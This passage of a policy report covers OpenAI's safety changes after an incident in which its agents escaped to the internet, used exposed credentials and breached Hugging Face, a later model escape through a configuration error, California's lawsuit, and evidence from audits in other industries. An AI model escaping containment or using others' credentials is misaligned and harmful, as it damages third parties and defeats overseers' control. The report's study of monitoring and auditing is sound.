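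In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described further changes. OpenAI now prepares safety cases, trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. However, it says only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which is not a commitment.

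Little outside evidence is available on most of these changes:

| Change | When | Known evidence from outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down the internal model | July | METR could not use it, but relied on OpenAI's explanation |
| Paused some training | August | None |
| Expanded monitoring | From August | METR and Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's monitoring and reported new vulnerabilities in October |
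| Stopped training and testing its strongest models for 11 days | September | None |
| Cut its most advanced training off from the live internet | By November | None |
| Introduced safety cases and reviews between stages | By November | None |
| Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | By November | Outsiders can see that OpenAI has not released it |

OpenAI tested its monitoring by replaying the agents' activity from the July attack. In the replay, the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is weak evidence about future attacks, because OpenAI had used what it knew about the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour.

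A better test came on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the live internet. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. Detection was much faster than in July, when the agents had internet access for 11 days before an alert exposed them. But a model still escaped two months after the attack, and OpenAI is the only source for the response times.

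OpenAI is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It is unclear whether the rewrite is finished. Until the new rules appear in a framework with definitions and a version number, a compliance reviewer would have to piece them together from blog posts and internal documents.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). The state claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance and violates California's Unfair Competition Law. It wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices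 and give up any profits from them.

These claims differ from an action under SB 53 for breaking a safety framework. The nuisance claim concerns whether OpenAI's practices endangered the public, so following a weak framework would not necessarily protect the company. The deception claim is closer to a compliance review, because the court would have to compare OpenAI's public assurances with its conduct. The possible remedies also go well beyond SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

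Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The number is an untested allegation, and it is hard to interpret without a definition of "incident". Eighty intrusions into other companies would be much more alarming than eighty cases of agents reaching a forbidden website.

The state also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. OpenAI's technical report gives this some support, because its agents had already reached the internet without permission in May and used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face's site. In OpenAI's defence, it had fixed the flaws it knew about on 5 and 6 July, and the agents then found new ones. The state may find it easier to show that OpenAI missed warnings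 than that it knowingly left out necessary safeguards.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general. Bonta's office, which served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, says the company has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents.

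The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that has also asked for information about the attack.

No court had ruled on California's claims as of the latest reports, which date from the days after the filing. If the case proceeds, the state could ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal records, which could include evidence about the safeguards and earlier warnings that METR's investigation did not cover.

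## Do phased adoption and audits produce lasting compliance in other industries?

Outside audits have improved compliance in some industries. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which companies no longer chose or paid their auditors, and a regulator punished the worst offenders. There is much less evidence that such improvements last, or that phasing in a requirement helps.

Homewood and colleagues note that outside compliance reviews are already common in finance, nuclear power, oil and gas, and aviation. This suggests that such reviews are practical, but an industry can use a check for decades without it achieving much. Better evidence of whether reviews work comes from studies that compare companies under one kind of audit with similar companies under another kind, or none.

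### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution in three seasons and reported to the state regulator. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports, and a plant without an audit could lose its water and electricity.

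Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant could cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform together with the regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010:

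| | Ordinary audits (240 plants) | Reformed audits (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checked the auditor | Almost nobody | Staff of independent engineering colleges, who repeated a random 20% of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A higher fee for more accurate auditors, in the second year only |

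In the second year, the average fee stayed at 45,000 rupees per audit, but the least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers had the colleges repeat readings at some of the plants with ordinary audits. Of the ordinary audit readings, 29% falsely showed pollution below the legal limit, many of them just under it. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), 59% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but ordinary audits cited only 7%.

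Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to report false compliance. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants in the reformed one. The difference therefore came mainly from the auditors' incentives, not their skill or character.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the other group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, gives this as a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction came from cleaner waste water. The change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

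However, the improvement came entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, from 57%, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases when a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in over 70% when it was more than ten times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had good reason to clean up once the regulator could see their true readings, while plants slightly over the limit had little to fear.

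The size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants with ordinary audits influence the average. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks the reduction from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue, with good reason, that the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had broken the rules before.

The experiment also can't show which part of the reform worked, because every plant in the reformed group got all of it. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomly assign the bonus separately. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher fee and still report inaccurately. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency. A government or industry that copied only one part should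 therefore expect a smaller effect, or none.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300. They warn that the effects could weaken over a longer period, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### More inspections and a slow reform

More frequent inspections achieved much less. A second experiment in Gujarat overlapped with the first and covered 960 plants, according to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The regulator inspected some plants twice as often, timing the extra visits at random. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that compliance rose only slightly, and they suspect that the extra inspections were poorly targeted. Choosing auditors at random helps prevent companies from influencing them, but inspecting at random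 can waste effort when inspectors already have a good idea of who the worst offenders are.

The audits were also useful only if the regulator acted on them. Manufacturers asked the Gujarat High Court to scrap the audit requirement, partly because the regulator had done nothing with the reports. In 2010 the court kept the audits and ordered the regulator to act on them, so that the data would not "collect dust in the archives of the office", according to a teaching case by Pande (2016).

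Gujarat took several years to extend the reform statewide. According to 3ie, which funds evaluations and supported the first experiment, the regulator approved changes in 2012 and issued the revised scheme in January 2015. Software that assigns auditors at random followed in March. Plants pay a fixed cost, and J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the scheme requires double-checking the auditors' work. Neither J-PAL account of the statewide scheme mentions the accuracy bonus, so the state may not have adopted the full package.

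India followed with national rules in August 2025. Rule 13 of the notification by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires random assignment, but the rules leave fees to later guidelines. Another rule still lists audits assigned by a project's owner as one of an auditor's tasks, which could weaken random assignment if officials read it broadly. The audits supplement government inspections.

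It is unclear whether pollution has stayed lower since the experiment. The auditing reform has lasted more than a decade, but without newly published back-checks, outsiders can't tell whether auditors still report as honestly as they did in 2010.

### Factory audits in supply chains

Large brands often commission audits of working conditions at their suppliers' factories. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed 16,795 such audits, which one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. They compared audits of the same factory under different circumstances, so lasting differences between factories cannot explain the results.

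| Circumstance | Violations recorded per audit |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer (8%) |
| At least one auditor had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer (4%) |
| The visit was unannounced | 0.2 more, which could be chance |
| The team's best-trained auditor had completed one more training course | 0.14 more |
| Second audit, compared with the first | 0.9 fewer |
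| Third audit, compared with the first | 2.2 fewer |
| Fourth audit, compared with the first | 2.8 fewer |

The effect of who paid for the audit was in the same direction as in the Gujarat experiment, but fairly small. One possible reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit, regardless of who paid. A factory that disliked its results therefore had less power over the auditing company than a plant in Gujarat had over its auditor.

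The decline in recorded violations over successive audits is the most encouraging result for lasting compliance, but factories may have either fixed the problems or learned what auditors look for and hidden it better. The researchers counted only the violations that auditors recorded. Nobody returned to measure the true number, whereas engineering colleges did so in Gujarat. The study is therefore good evidence about auditors' behaviour but weaker evidence about working conditions.

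The returning auditors found slightly fewer violations even after the researchers accounted for the number of earlier audits. Familiarity may have made them more lenient, as critics of embedded evaluators fear. But more experienced auditors recorded more violations, up to a point, so a company that changes its auditors should try to choose equally experienced replacements.

*Improving Working Conditions in Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2020) found that audited suppliers improved more when they faced a greater risk of public exposure. An earlier version of the study (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) reported that they also improved more when auditors were highly trained and when the programme signalled a cooperative approach, especially when it combined the two. This suggests that tougher audits are not always better. An auditor may need a factory's help to find the cause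 of a problem, even if the threat of exposure makes managers willing to fix it.

A good audit result can also be badly wrong. *Monitoring the Monitors*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, describes factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan that had done well in audits or gained certificates shortly before fatal fires. A few cases don't show how often audits fail, but a brand that relied on those audits had no warning of the danger.

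### Hospitals that improve for a week

American hospitals provide the clearest evidence that improved performance can end when inspectors leave. Inspectors from the Joint Commission, the main body that accredits these hospitals, arrive unannounced and stay for several days. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used data from 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012 to compare older patients admitted during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after it.

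Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of other patients. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers estimated the gap at 0.12 percentage points, or about one death for every 830 admissions. Mortality rose again after the inspectors left.

The comparison is persuasive because the inspection dates were secret, so they could not have affected when patients fell ill. The hospitals also had no time to prepare, so staff must have acted differently while the inspectors were there. The researchers could not establish what staff did differently. They also did not test whether accreditation improves hospitals over many years, since every hospital in the study went through it.

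The hospital result is a reason to be cautious when everyone at an AI developer follows the rules during a short visit. An embedded evaluator might extend the good behaviour by staying longer. But the hospital study covered visits of only a few days, so it can't show whether staff would keep up the extra care for months or get used to being watched.

### Voluntary codes and certificates

Safety frameworks at AI developers began as voluntary promises, much like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The industry set it up after the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Members promised to follow codes on safety and pollution. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared American plants belonging to members and non-members between 1987 and 1996. They found no sign that members improved faster than non-members,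 and some evidence that members improved more slowly.

During those years, the industry neither required outside checks nor punished members that ignored the codes. King and Lenox think this allowed companies to join for the sake of their reputation and do little else. The study doesn't prove that membership slowed companies' progress, because it was not an experiment and companies that expected to struggle may have been more eager to join. Still, if the programme had a large effect, it would probably have been visible over ten years.

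The American industry association later required its members to obtain outside certification. King and Lenox's data end before that, so they can't show whether certification fixed the problem.

Research on ISO 14001 suggests that certification may not be enough to ensure that a company follows a standard in its daily work. ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management, similar in design to the AI management standard for which Anthropic holds a certificate. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, compared facilities that had all been certified. Those that had built the standard into their daily work had better environmental results than those that had implemented it poorly. A customer who saw only the certificates could not have told the two groups apart. Well-run facilities may both implement standards better and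 pollute less, so the study doesn't show that careful implementation caused the whole difference.

### Phased audits of financial controls

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed, is the closest well-studied parallel to a phased audit requirement. Section 404 requires a public company's managers to assess its internal financial controls and its auditor to give an opinion on them. Larger companies had to comply from late 2004. Regulators gave more time to companies with less than $75 million of shares held by outside investors.

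They then postponed the audit of controls for these smaller companies several times. In 2010, before the requirement had taken effect for them, Congress made the exemption permanent. The larger companies have had their controls audited every year since 2004.

The delay let researchers compare companies just above the $75 million line with similar ones just below it. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) found that companies subject to the rules reported their earnings more cautiously, as the act's supporters had intended. But the rules were expensive, and they reduced the market value of small companies overall.

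Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) studied the later exemption in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*. They estimated that exempt companies saved on audit fees, but that some had weak controls they did not disclose, and that the resulting losses were larger than the savings. The two studies measure different costs in different periods, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that the audits improved reporting, but that it is still debatable whether they were worth the price for small companies.

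Neither study compares a duty introduced in stages with the same duty introduced all at once, so neither tests phasing itself. The postponements do show that phasing carries a danger, because the companies with the latest deadlines have the most time to argue for an exemption. Their argument may be sound, as it partly was here.

### A phased safety duty that was finished late

American railways had a better outcome. In 2008, after a head-on collision in California killed 25 people, Congress ordered many railways to install positive train control by the end of 2015. The system brakes a train automatically if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. Most railways were going to miss the deadline, so Congress moved it to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railways that met conditions such as having installed the equipment.

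In December 2020, five years after the original deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration announced that positive train control was working on all of the roughly 57,500 miles of route that required it.

The railway case is only one example, and nobody knows what would have happened with a single fixed date. But it had features that many AI safety commitments lack. The final requirement was specific, regulators could count the miles completed, and extra time depended on progress that a railway could prove. A goal such as "improve monitoring" could be delayed in the same way, but no one could measure the delay or tell whether the work was complete.

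### Who appoints and pays the reviewer

The strongest finding that applies to AI is that a company should not choose and pay its own auditor. AI developers can reward a lenient reviewer with more work, just as plants in Gujarat could. False reports were common there even though the state already limited how long a firm could audit one plant, required technical qualifications, and threatened dishonest auditors with losing their licence.

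AI reviewers may care more about their reputations than pollution auditors did, because there are few of them and their reports attract attention. Duflo and colleagues accept that a concentrated market can give auditors better incentives, but they think recent American history shows that concentration isn't enough without supervision. They cite a study comparing the credit ratings of an agency paid by the companies it rated with those of an agency paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency stood to win more business from that company. A small number of well-known AI reviewers could still have this problem.

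Random assignment of auditors is harder to copy. With hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, no plant could predict its auditor. If only three organisations could review a leading AI developer, the developer would have a good idea which one it would get, and one of the three might have a conflict of interest. The small pool matters less than it seems, because an outside body could also take the choice away from the developer by appointing the reviewer on merit.

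Reassigning reviewers every year would also be a mistake. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to invest a lot in understanding a client, as in financial audits. Returning auditors recorded 4% fewer violations in the supply-chain study, but that would be a small drawback compared with the benefit of having a reviewer who understands the AI developer.

### Back-checks, penalties and surprise

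Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet, typically about ten days later. An AI model may have changed by then, and two competent evaluators can test it in different ways and both be right. Records of compliance are easier to recheck. If a reviewer reports that an officer signed off on a model before its release, a second reviewer can examine the same signature and server log a year later, provided the developer has kept them.

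The back-checks should cover individual findings, because there are too few developers to sample whole reviews. With twelve developers, repeating 20% of the reviews would mean repeating only two or three a year. But if a reviewer rates 200 controls and wrongly passes five, a second team that rechecks a random 40 of the 200 (also 20%) has about a 68% chance of including at least one of the five. A reviewer who knew this would take a considerable risk by passing a control without looking at it.

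In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants cleaned up and the minor offenders barely changed, which fit the regulator's habit of penalizing mainly the worst polluters. An AI developer facing an accurate audit might likewise fix whatever could bring a lawsuit and ignore its smaller breaches. That would work well if regulators correctly identified the dangerous breaches, but poorly if they punished missing paperwork, which is easy to prove, more severely than a weak safeguard.

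The evidence for unannounced audits is weaker than their popularity suggests. Factory auditors did not clearly find more violations when they arrived unannounced, and unannounced hospital inspections improved care only briefly. In Gujarat, the audits took place on dates arranged in advance, and only the checks on the auditors' work were unannounced. Surprise is probably most useful against problems that a company can hide in a few days, such as a monitor that is switched off. It adds little when the evidence is dated logs that the developer can't easily alter.

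The evidence for regular, repeated audits is stronger, because recorded violations fell with each factory audit and the effect on hospitals disappeared after the inspectors left. But the second Gujarat experiment gives reason not to simply increase the number of visits. Reviewing a developer's most capable new model is more important than rechecking a product that has not changed.

### Where the comparison breaks down

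Researchers in Gujarat could measure pollution, so they could discover that auditors were lying and check whether honest audits made the water cleaner. Safety frameworks mostly address catastrophes that have not happened. If a developer is audited for ten years without a catastrophe, the audits may have helped, or the danger may never have been as great as people feared. Researchers would have to study more frequent events, such as missed tests, escaped agents or attempts to get past a filter, and assume that preventing these also makes a catastrophe less likely.

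There are also too few AI developers for a convincing experiment. With 473 plants, unusual ones tended to balance out between the two groups. If a researcher randomly assigned six of the twelve developers with frameworks to a new kind of audit, the result could depend on which group included Anthropic or OpenAI. Randomly choosing commitments or controls within each company would give a larger sample, but a company might improve everywhere once it knew an auditor was coming.

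The speed of AI development also makes a developer's audits harder to compare over time than a factory's. A plant in Gujarat could discharge similar waste water in both years of the experiment, whereas Anthropic issued nine versions of its safety policy in less than three years. A developer's fourth yearly review might cover different models, staff and commitments from its first, so a fall in breaches could mean better compliance or easier rules. Reviewers could reduce this problem by asking a few of the same basic questions every year, such as whether the developer finished the required tests before each release.

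The slow pace of reform in these industries is perhaps the most worrying difference from AI. Gujarat began its experiment in 2009 and introduced random assignment across the state in 2015, while the railways took twelve years to finish installing one technology. AI developers expect their models to change enormously in far less time. Legislators who wait for equally good evidence about AI audits would probably get it too late to use. They therefore have more reason to borrow the tested parts of other systems now and to require records that would show whether those parts work for AI.

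AI developers have one practical advantage over factories and hospitals because much of their work leaves a digital record. An auditor in Gujarat saw a plant for about three days a year, and hospital inspectors could not watch what happened after they left. An AI developer can log every model it runs, every test and every approval throughout the year. If an outside reviewer can confirm that the logs are complete and unaltered, a company has much less to gain from behaving well only during the reviewer's visits.
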